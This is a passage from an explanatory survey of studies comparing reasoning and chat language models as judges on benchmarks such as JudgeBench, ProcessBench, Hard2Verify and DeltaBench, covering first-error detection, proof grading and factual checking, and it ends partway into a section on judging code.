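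### Stronger judges have less to gain

In the *JudgeBench* column, the gain shrinks as the chat model gets better, from 19.4 points to 9.9, 3.0 and −3.7. The four chat models' scores span 24 points, while the four reasoning models' scores span only four, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how well the chat model judged. The gain may shrink because newer chat models write out more of their reasoning in the visible reply, but nobody has tested that explanation on these pairs.

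The results from Zhang and colleagues are less clear on this point. Thinking raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3 judges from 70.0% to 78.4% at 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% at 4 billion and from 82.2% to 87.9% at 8 billion. The two larger models gained fewer percentage points, but thinking removed between a quarter and a third of the errors at every size. They report that picking the better of the two settings for each item adds steadily less accuracy as judges get larger, because larger judges get more items right without thinking. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 67.3%, with a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, which scored 79.9%. That difference is larger than the gain from thinking in the Qwen3 model of the same size.

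Two studies from 2026 use more recent judges. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Gemma 4 31B judged pairs drawn from 32 questions in RewardBench 2. Thinking, capped at 1,024 tokens, raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 80.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from naming a winner more often, since accuracy among the verdicts that named one barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.6%. When the prompt also included three worked examples, thinking raised accuracy among those verdicts from 83.8% to 88.8%. With only 32 questions, neither result is very secure.

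*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares default and low reasoning effort in judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a task of classifying accuracy, the scores were 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous items, which left much more room to improve, they were 64.2% and 64.5%. This suggests that a little reasoning does as well as a lot on some tasks, though the comparison doesn't include judges with no reasoning.

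### The gains side by side

Change in accuracy from the chat model (or thinking off) to the reasoning model (or thinking on), in percentage points:

| Study | Judges | Mathematics, code and other reasoning | Ordinary chat or open-ended | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | +18.8 | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | +21.1 | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 |
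| | Qwen3-4B | +19.0 | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B, multilingual | +20.3 | −0.1 | +10.9 | +4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | largest gains | no figure | no figure | small or negative |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1 | +5.0 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini | +11.1 | +0.1 | no such category | no such category |

The DeepSeek pair, V3 and R1, fits the general pattern worst. On RewardBench, R1's largest gain over V3 is on ordinary chat. Its gain on Reasoning is only 2.1 points, but V3 already scored 92.7% there, so the gain equals 29% of V3's errors. On Chat Hard, R1 scored lower than V3 (81.6% against 85.1%), even though there was room to improve. Huang and colleagues also report category scores for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, but those scores do not match the reported totals.

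Thinking helped in more categories in the study by Jayarao and colleagues than in the other studies, partly because their models were small. The gain on ordinary chat had nearly vanished by 4 billion parameters. The smallest model also often failed to give a verdict in the required format, with thinking on or off, so its scores partly measure whether it could follow the prompt. Small size explains the gain on Chat Hard less well, because that gain grew as the models got larger. The DeepSeek pair suggests that it may shrink in much larger judges, but one pair is weak evidence.

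The two Qwen3 studies' safety results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues report some losses where Jayarao and colleagues found only small gains, but Zhang and colleagues also used the safety items from RewardBench 2 and had different prompts. The changes are so close to zero that either difference could turn a small gain into a loss.

The overall gain also depends on the mix of tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain across RewardBench's four categories is 10.5 points if each category counts equally and 13.0 if each item does, because nearly half the items are mathematics or code, where the gains are larger. RewardBench 2, as Zhang and colleagues used it, has only a tenth of its items in mathematics and no code category. A judge that reasons equally well could therefore show a much smaller overall gain there.

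## Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution

Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution is harder for a judge than comparing two answers, because the judge has to follow another model's argument and identify where it fails. When comparing answers, it can sometimes succeed by solving the problem itself and checking which response has the same final answer. Reasoning models have some of their largest leads over chat models on finding the first wrong step, although the lead shrinks or reverses in some versions of the task. The usual test is *ProcessBench*.

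### What the judge has to find

Zheng and colleagues label only the first error, which avoids disagreements about later steps like one in the cosine problem. Step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). A later step correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, because cosine is an even function, but this leads to n = 28 when the right answer is 152. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether to call that later step an error.

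QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, got this item right. Its critique marks steps 0 and 1 as correct, questions step 2 ("Wait a minute, is that correct?") and goes through some related identities before testing θ = 30°. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the identity fails, and the model gives step 2 as its answer.

*ProcessBench* contains 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade school) and 1,000 each from MATH (competitions), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both largely olympiad level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. The annotators counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, and missing conditions or justifications as errors.

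The annotators' labels are less reliable on hard problems, even though they could consult reference solutions, which the judges do not get. The first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions, but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contained errors. The rest needed a fourth or fifth annotator.

Checking steps matters even when the final answer is right. In the Omni-MATH set, 259 solutions reach the right answer through a faulty step. A judge that compared only final answers would pass all of them, and reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer would reward them. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so such solutions may be less common with current models.

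### How the score works

A judge can do well on sound solutions by approving everything, or catch more errors by being suspicious of everything. *ProcessBench* therefore combines two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions on which the judge names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions on which it answers −1, meaning no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

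F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty) × (accuracy on sound) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

A judge that scores 40% on faulty solutions and 95% on correct ones has an F1 of 56.3, well below the average of the two scores, 67.5. A judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0. One small chat model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, came close to this on Omni-MATH, where it accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and located 0.9% of the errors, for an F1 of 1.8.

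### The first results

These F1 scores are from December 2024. The researchers used the most common of eight verdicts for each of the two Qwen judges and a single verdict for each of the two OpenAI judges.

| Judge | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 |
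| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Best process reward model | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

o1-mini beats GPT-4o by 14 points on grade-school problems and by 36 on OlympiadBench. Greater strictness alone cannot explain the larger gap, because on OlympiadBench o1-mini both located more of the errors (80.2% against 45.8%) and accepted more of the correct solutions (95.6% against 58.4%).

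o1-mini did more than check final answers. It correctly identified the first wrong step in about 568 (74.8%) of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Only 500 of the 759 had a wrong final answer, so o1-mini found the error in at least 68 solutions whose final answer was right.

The two Qwen judges come from the same model family, so they make a closer comparison than GPT-4o and o1-mini, but their 22-point gap depends heavily on the voting. When Zheng and colleagues ran each model once, always taking its most likely next word, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged about 49 and the other Qwen judge about 45. In that run, QwQ-32B-Preview gave the wrong verdict on a third of the correct grade-school solutions, compared with about 5% after voting. The model seems unlikely to have found them so difficult, and may instead have often failed to finish with a usable verdict.

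A later study, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), gives firmer evidence. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 45.0 in a single pass and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, scored 75.5. The gain was 20 points on GSM8K, 31 on MATH and about 36 on each of the two olympiad sets, so it again grew with difficulty.

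### Reasoning judges against process reward models

A process reward model scores every step, and the first step it marks as wrong becomes its answer. Such models did badly in December 2024, apparently because of how developers labeled their training data. Math-Shepherd, a typical example, counts a step as good if solutions continued from it often reach the right final answer. That measure depends on which model writes the continuation. It also gives credit to bad steps when a model reaches the right answer by a wrong route, which happens often on hard problems. The best model in the table learned from human labels.

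Process reward models then improved quickly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3, beating single passes of both R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the finished version of QwQ-32B, but not o1-mini. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tests two ways for a prompted judge to catch up: taking a majority vote over eight verdicts, or showing the judge the solution up to each step and asking about that step alone. The solutions average about 7.6 steps, so both methods use roughly eight times as much compute as a single pass. The table gives average F1 scores, with the vote for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct taken from the original *ProcessBench* results.

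| Judge | Single pass | Vote of eight | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | 49.3 | 60.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Asking about each step separately brought the two newer reasoning judges level with the specialized model, which is more than twice their size. Adding votes raised both to about 82. The chat model gained 15 points from the change of method alone, half of its single-pass gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A reasoning model evidently looks at every step without being told to, and a user can get some of that benefit from a chat model by asking it to do the same. The chat model was still 19 points behind.

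Small differences between these scores mean little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 54.5 on *ProcessBench* in this study and about 61 in *DeepCritic* (2025), a paper on training models to criticize solutions. The original o1-mini score of 87.9 is still the highest among the prompted judges used for comparison in *GPRM* (November 2026), a paper on process reward models.

### The right step for the wrong reason

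A judge may pick the right step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several such cases. In a problem about handshakes, the judge correctly picked step 2, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem, it picked the right step but missed the error, a misuse of Pythagoras' theorem.

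They therefore designed a test in which the judge must also write a correction that reaches a right solution. They relaxed the other requirement, accepting a step next to the labeled one, because an error often spans two steps and either could be called the first. On this test, which adds a fifth set of problems to the four in *ProcessBench*, o1-mini averaged 58.9 and the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 37.8. The scores on the four shared sets show where the extra requirement hurts (the original scores here are for single verdicts):

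| Judge and test | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, original test | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| o1-mini, with correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, original test | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |

The objection is partly right, but these drops make it look stronger than it is. To pass, a judge has to finish an olympiad problem correctly, and someone can see that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is false without being able to finish the problem. On grade-school and competition problems, which are easier to finish, o1-mini lost only five to eight points. It still leads the chat model on all four sets, although its lead on Omni-MATH falls from about 34 points to 19. Lucky or shallow hits therefore cannot account for most of its lead, at least on the easier problems.

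### Solutions by stronger models

The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from fairly weak models, and most of the problems have a short final answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions. Human experts spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps, and they marked a step wrong if it relied on an unproved claim or an earlier mistake.

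The first-error scores use the same F1 formula:

| Judge | Type | *Hard2Verify* | *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 69.7 | |
| o3 | reasoning | 57.3 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 45.4 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | reasoning | 39.3 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 21.3 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | chat | 16.4 | 61.2 |
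| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat | 2.5 | 58.0 |

The weak judges fail by approving almost everything. Pandit and colleagues also report the plain average of each judge's two accuracies, and the accuracies themselves can be calculated from the two summary scores. GPT-4.1 accepted about 93% of the correct solutions and located about 12% of the errors, while Llama accepted about 98% and located about 1%. In one typical failure, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single input, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, as judge, accepted the step.

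Reasoning models tend to rank higher, but thinking is not enough on its own, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 39.3 with thinking on. It was also the weakest of the three solvers, with four fully correct solutions out of 72. The judges that catch errors tend to be the ones that can solve such problems, but this doesn't show whether they catch errors by solving the problem again.

Varying one model's effort setting better separates the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. When labeling every step, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 61.5 at low effort and 74.6 at high effort. The smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5 improved by about an eighth. Voting among as many as 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. This fits the *ProcessBench* results, where voting greatly improved the inconsistent QwQ-32B-Preview but added only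 about two points to the more consistent reasoning judges.

Asking the judge to label every step, then taking the first one marked wrong, raised GPT-5's first-error score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9. Unlike in the step-by-step method above, the judge labels the whole solution in a single reply, so it can still spend little reasoning on each step. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on the intended judge.

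They also had the three solvers judge their own solutions. On most problems, a model labeled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model could match the share it had written correctly by approving every step, so exceeding that share only shows that it judges better than if it had approved everything.

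### Planted errors and raw chains of thought

Reasoning helps much less on two other benchmarks. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain a particular fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, in which judges read the raw chains of thought of reasoning models, divided into sections, and identify every section with an error.

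Each cell gives the chat model's score followed by the reasoning model's. The scales differ between columns, and the DeltaBench scores cover only its mathematics problems.

| Pair | *ProcessBench* | *PRMBench* | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1-mini | 61.9 → 87.9 | 66.8 → 68.8 | 28.6 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.0 → 75.5 | not tested | 22.3 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | R1 only: 67.8 | 27.0 → 24.2 |

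The small gain on *PRMBench* is more likely due to its planted faults than to easy problems. Its solutions come from a collection built on MATH, and o1-mini led GPT-4o by 25 points on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, so problems of this kind can show a large gain. Some of the planted faults, such as redundancy, are not mathematical errors, so extra checking of the mathematics may not reveal them. Faulty labels may also contribute, since volunteers who inspected a tenth of the items found up to 8% of the changes incorrect or unreasonable. Models still have plenty of room to improve, since people scored 83.8 and no model scored above 68.8. The o1-mini and R1 scores cover only 394 of the 6,216 items.

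The DeltaBench result is more striking, because the reasoning judge does worse in all three pairs. The chains are long, averaging about 4,400 tokens and 16 sections, and all the judges did worse on longer ones. The chains also contain many false starts, and the annotators found that about two-thirds of the models' attempts to reconsider their work were useless. A judge trained to write such chains may be too lenient about mistakes in them, or may lose track of which attempt it is checking.

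R1 wrote some of the chains and scored 36% lower on those than on other models' chains, so judging its own work may explain some of its result. That cannot explain o1-mini's result, because o1-mini wrote none of the chains. These were all early reasoning models, and newer ones may do better. Still, a lead on tidy written solutions does not guarantee a lead on raw reasoning, which matters to anyone who wants a judge to monitor another model's chain of thought. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the first-error task to the actions of agents that use tools, and compares several models with thinking on and off.

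### Grading whole proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, and graders may want a mark out of seven as well as the location of the error. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in correct proofs to make 48 solutions worth different marks. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

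kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in marks, so a four-mark difference counts 16 times as much as a one-mark difference. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two human experts scored 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

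Every model stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. In single runs with the reference and scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 marks too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Ospanov and colleagues ran the models with thinking on unless they noted otherwise, so their main results show how well reasoning models grade, but not how much the reasoning contributes.

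Judges do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably flag wrong proofs, even subtly wrong ones, and err mainly in giving partial credit. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tests judges on 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs, giving them a reference solution each time. On pass or fail, the best cheap open models were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The paper attributes this to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out.

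A reference solution does not help every judge. Some of the smaller models that Ospanov and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts without one. Many of them could not follow the reference and invented details instead. A new theorem has no reference solution, so the score of 0.53 is more relevant in that case.

Reasoning models can also help human graders. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a large collection of model-written proofs that people marked as correct or incorrect. During the project, the graders began receiving o4-mini's summaries of each proof's possible problems. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

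## Picking the correct answer: mathematics, logic and factual knowledge

Reasoning models also lead at picking the correct one of two finished answers. Their lead is large on logic puzzles and much smaller on factual questions, although both have definite answers. The main evidence comes from *JudgeBench*.

### How the pairs are made

Tan and colleagues took their knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each. The logic puzzles and mathematics problems come from LiveBench, whose sources include zebra puzzles (working out who lives in which house from a list of clues) and American mathematics contests. The programming problems come from coding contests.

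Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. GPT-4o answered 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions five times each, and only 347 questions produced both. The researchers then drew 11 pairs at random from each discipline, 154 in total.

Besides sharing one model's style, the right and wrong answers are similar in length, averaging 562 and 561 tokens.

The pairs are hardest for GPT-4o, partly because the wrong answers are its own mistakes and partly because the pairs come mostly from questions it answers inconsistently. If GPT-4o gets a question right 95% of the time, five attempts include both a right and a wrong answer only about 23% of the time, compared with about 94% if it gets the question right half the time. A model that solves a problem inconsistently will probably also be inconsistent when comparing two solutions to it, but the same question may be easy for another model. GPT-4o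 is the baseline in the comparisons below, so the gains over it may be somewhat inflated.

### Scores by category

The same prompt instructed all five judges in this table to solve the problem themselves before comparing the answers. The scores are percentages under the swapped-order rule.

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Logic (98) | Mathematics (56) | Code (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
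| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than GPT-4o by 28.6 points on logic, 8.4 on knowledge and 5.4 on mathematics. The gain in points is smallest on mathematics, but GPT-4o had less room to improve there. R1 made 62% fewer errors than GPT-4o on logic, 21% fewer on mathematics and 17% fewer on knowledge. The other three reasoning models also had their smallest percentage reduction in errors on knowledge.

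### How certain the gains are

With only 56 mathematics pairs, each pair is worth 1.8 points. o1-preview's lead of 10.7 points over GPT-4o comes from six pairs, 48 right against 42. An approximate 95% confidence interval for such a lead is:

gain ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' scores as fractions and n is the number of pairs. Applied to the table above, the formula gives these gains over GPT-4o in percentage points:

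| Judge | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | +7.8 (−3.3 to 18.9) | +8.2 (−5.6 to 21.9) | +7.1 (−8.0 to 22.3) |
| o1-preview | +15.6 (4.7 to 26.5) | +25.5 (12.8 to 38.2) | +10.7 (−3.9 to 25.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +8.4 (−2.6 to 19.5) | +28.6 (16.2 to 41.0) | +5.4 (−10.0 to 20.7) |
| o3-mini, high effort | +16.9 (6.1 to 27.7) | +35.7 (24.2 to 47.3) | +12.5 (−1.8 to 26.8) |

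All the mathematics intervals include zero, but they are probably too wide. The formula treats the two judges as if they had seen different pairs, but they saw the same ones and probably found many of the same ones hard. In the most favorable case for o1-preview, it got every pair right that GPT-4o did, plus six more. Two equally good judges would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If o1-preview instead got eight pairs right that GPT-4o missed, and missed two that GPT-4o got right, the figure is 11%. These 56 pairs are too few to establish a lead in mathematics, though the much larger *ProcessBench* makes a lead easy to believe.

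The evidence for a difference between logic and knowledge is stronger. R1 gained 20 points more on logic than on knowledge (interval about 4 to 37), and o3-mini gained 19 points more (interval about 3 to 35). For o1-preview the difference is 10 points, which could be chance.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether 154 knowledge pairs were enough by expanding the set to 770. Six chat models kept the same ranking, and their scores moved by at most 4.3 points. The check did not include a reasoning model.

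### Deriving an answer and recalling one

A zebra puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge that works through the clues carefully will reach the answer. Exam questions often require knowledge that isn't in the text. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. The answer is the left lateral pterygoid, which pulls the left side of the jaw forward. A judge can only guess unless it has learned what this muscle does, in which case it needs only a step or two of reasoning.

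Within *JudgeBench*, comparing o3-mini at different effort settings is the best test of whether missing facts explain the small gain on knowledge, because the setting doesn't change the model's stored knowledge. At high effort, o3-mini got 20 more of the 98 logic pairs right than at low effort, but only seven more of the 154 knowledge pairs. At medium effort, it got 17 more logic pairs right than at low effort, and one fewer knowledge pair.

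Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, also fits the explanation. It got 96 knowledge pairs right, as many as o3-mini at medium effort and five more than R1, but trailed o3-mini by 20 points on both logic and mathematics. Claude evidently matched o3-mini on knowledge without a long chain of thought, probably because it had learned more of the facts. Reasoning may still have raised o3-mini's knowledge score.

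The strongest version of the explanation, that thinking cannot help at all with knowledge, is wrong or at least unproven. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort both beat GPT-4o by about 16 points on knowledge, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero. The two models may have more factual knowledge than GPT-4o. But the category also includes physics and chemistry, where a question may need a calculation, and a judge with partial knowledge of a fact may be able to rule out some of the options by thinking. Scores by discipline would help to separate these possibilities, but Tan and colleagues don't report them.

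More recent judges show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found a gap between GPT-6 Astra and JEV, which writes no reasoning, of 27.6 points on logic puzzles, 14.3 on mathematics and 7.0 on expert knowledge. They describe the difference as one between verdicts that a judge can read off the text and verdicts that it must derive. Expert knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the judge may need a fact that is neither in the text nor derivable from it.

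Their other results help separate these cases. GPT-4.1 mini is a chat model, and GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model run at low effort. The last three tasks come from HaluEval, a collection of model outputs labeled for invented or unsupported claims.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct answer (*JudgeBench*) | 64.0% | 90.9% |
| Check a short answer against supplied evidence | 86.1% | 88.9% |
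| Check a summary against its document | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Check a general reply with no source | 54.0% | 56.0% |

GPT-5.4 is much newer than the other judge, so reasoning can't explain all of its 27-point lead on *JudgeBench*. Its being newer also makes its tiny lead on the factual tasks more striking. A judge that is given the evidence has little left to derive. Both judges are near chance when there is no source, yet GPT-5.4's stated confidence still averaged 96%.

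Bad labels may hide some of the gain on these factual tasks. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck a sample of the short answers without seeing the labels or the verdicts. JEV and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the label on 26 of these answers, and in 24 of those cases the evidence did not support the label.

Supplying the correct answer closes most of the gap on *JudgeBench*. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 models of the same kind as JEV. GPT-5.6, with thinking on, wrote a short reference answer to each question, and the models then checked which response agreed with it. The weakest, Kev-4B, improved from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 reached between 90% and 93%, about level with the best reasoning judges. A reference answer helps with both kinds of question because it can supply a missing fact or a missing derivation. However, this only moves the difficulty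 to the model that writes the reference, which may get it wrong.

### When the answer comes with its reasoning

In *JudgeBench*, the wrong response usually includes its working, which may look as careful as the right response's. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied how much such working sways a judge that sees a single answer. Several models answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Each judge then assessed every answer twice, once with and once without the chain of thought that led to it. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

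When asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman. Its chain of thought put the song on the wrong album and included a plausible story about a fan. Such a story may convince judges with little knowledge of the subject.

The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, a dataset where each question asks for a single fact. The percentages are calculated from the totals that Tu and colleagues report.

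| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, alone | With chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, alone | With chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's chains misled the weak judge but helped two of the strong ones catch errors. Claude, one of those two, also became too strict, rejecting 44% of the correct answers instead of 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1's chains misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suggest that its chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Claude's verdicts on those answers were right 90% of the time without the chain and 56% with it.

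Showing a judge the reasoning chains can make it accept more wrong answers, but this is easy to miss when most answers are correct. About 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers to grade-school math problems were correct, so a judge that accepted nearly all of them would look accurate. With the chains visible, Qwen3-8B as judge accepted 99% of them, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the chains raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 53% to 84%. Results for stronger judges varied, with Claude accepting fewer wrong answers after seeing the chains and GPT-4o slightly more.

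To test what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each chain, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers, 45% of which were correct, stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. When the statements were placed at the end of the chain instead, GPT-4o still accepted 39%. Making all four statements false had no consistent further effect. The judges apparently reacted to how smoothly the chain read, which is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is true.

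The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, to save computation, so the study doesn't show whether a reasoning judge would resist a convincing chain of thought. A reasoning judge might check the steps, but on a factual question it may have only its own memory to check a claim against. In the DeltaBench results, early reasoning models found fewer errors in raw chains of thought than chat models did, which is another reason not to assume that a reasoning judge would resist. Pairwise judgment may be safer, because both responses include their reasoning and some of its influence should cancel out.

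### How much room JudgeBench has left

By late 2026, the best scores on *JudgeBench* were close to 95%. Subramanian reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with thinking on and 84.4% with it off, when the prompt allowed only a verdict and a probability. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders, and Li and colleagues showed each pair in one order, while Tan and colleagues required a correct verdict in both orders. The stricter rule makes little difference for the best judges. Opus changed its verdict on 2.6% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so it would score at least 92% under that rule.

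The best judges no longer score much lower on knowledge than on other categories. Subramanian lists Opus's four category scores without naming the categories, but the category sizes and the overall score imply 94% on knowledge, 96% on logic, 92% on mathematics and 98% on code. This suggests that Opus knows most of the facts that the older models lacked. Subramanian did not test Opus with thinking off, so the effect of thinking on its knowledge score is unknown.

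Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 pairs, and their scores imply that the labels favored GPT-6 on 60 of these and JEV on nine. The human checker sided with JEV on only one pair and could not decide on 11, so the checker did not confirm at least eight of GPT-6's 24 apparent errors. One person's opinion on hard exam questions is weak evidence, but it suggests that a perfect judge would score somewhat below 100%.

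The best models therefore score close to the maximum on *JudgeBench*. Opus leads GPT-5.6 by five or six pairs, too few to say which is better. The 270 pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers don't solve this problem, because GPT-6 scored about 95% on them. They are harder for the models without written reasoning that Subramanian tested on both sets, which scored between 74% and 78% on them.

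Smaller judges can still improve a lot with thinking. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% with thinking off and 84.0% with up to 4,000 tokens of thinking, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 without thinking. Subramanian ran the thinking version with each pair of answers in only one order. The model reached the token limit on 63% of the pairs and had to answer from unfinished reasoning, but those verdicts were right 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the rest. On a laptop, the median verdict took nearly two minutes.

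## Judging code

Often a program has no good tests, or it depends on other software that takes time to set up, so the judge has to decide from the code alone. Reasoning models do this much better than chat models, but they still miss errors that running the program would reveal. There is little evidence that they are better than chat models at judging whether code is readable or well organized.

### Reading a program without running it

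The judge first has to work out from the specification what the program should do. It then chooses some inputs and traces the program, following it line by line and keeping track of the values. The inputs should include edge cases, which lie at the limits of what the program handles. Suppose the task is to find the largest total of k consecutive prices in a list:

```python
def best_total(prices, k):
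    total = sum(prices[:k])
    best = total
    for i in range(k, len(prices) - 1):
        total += prices[i] - prices[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

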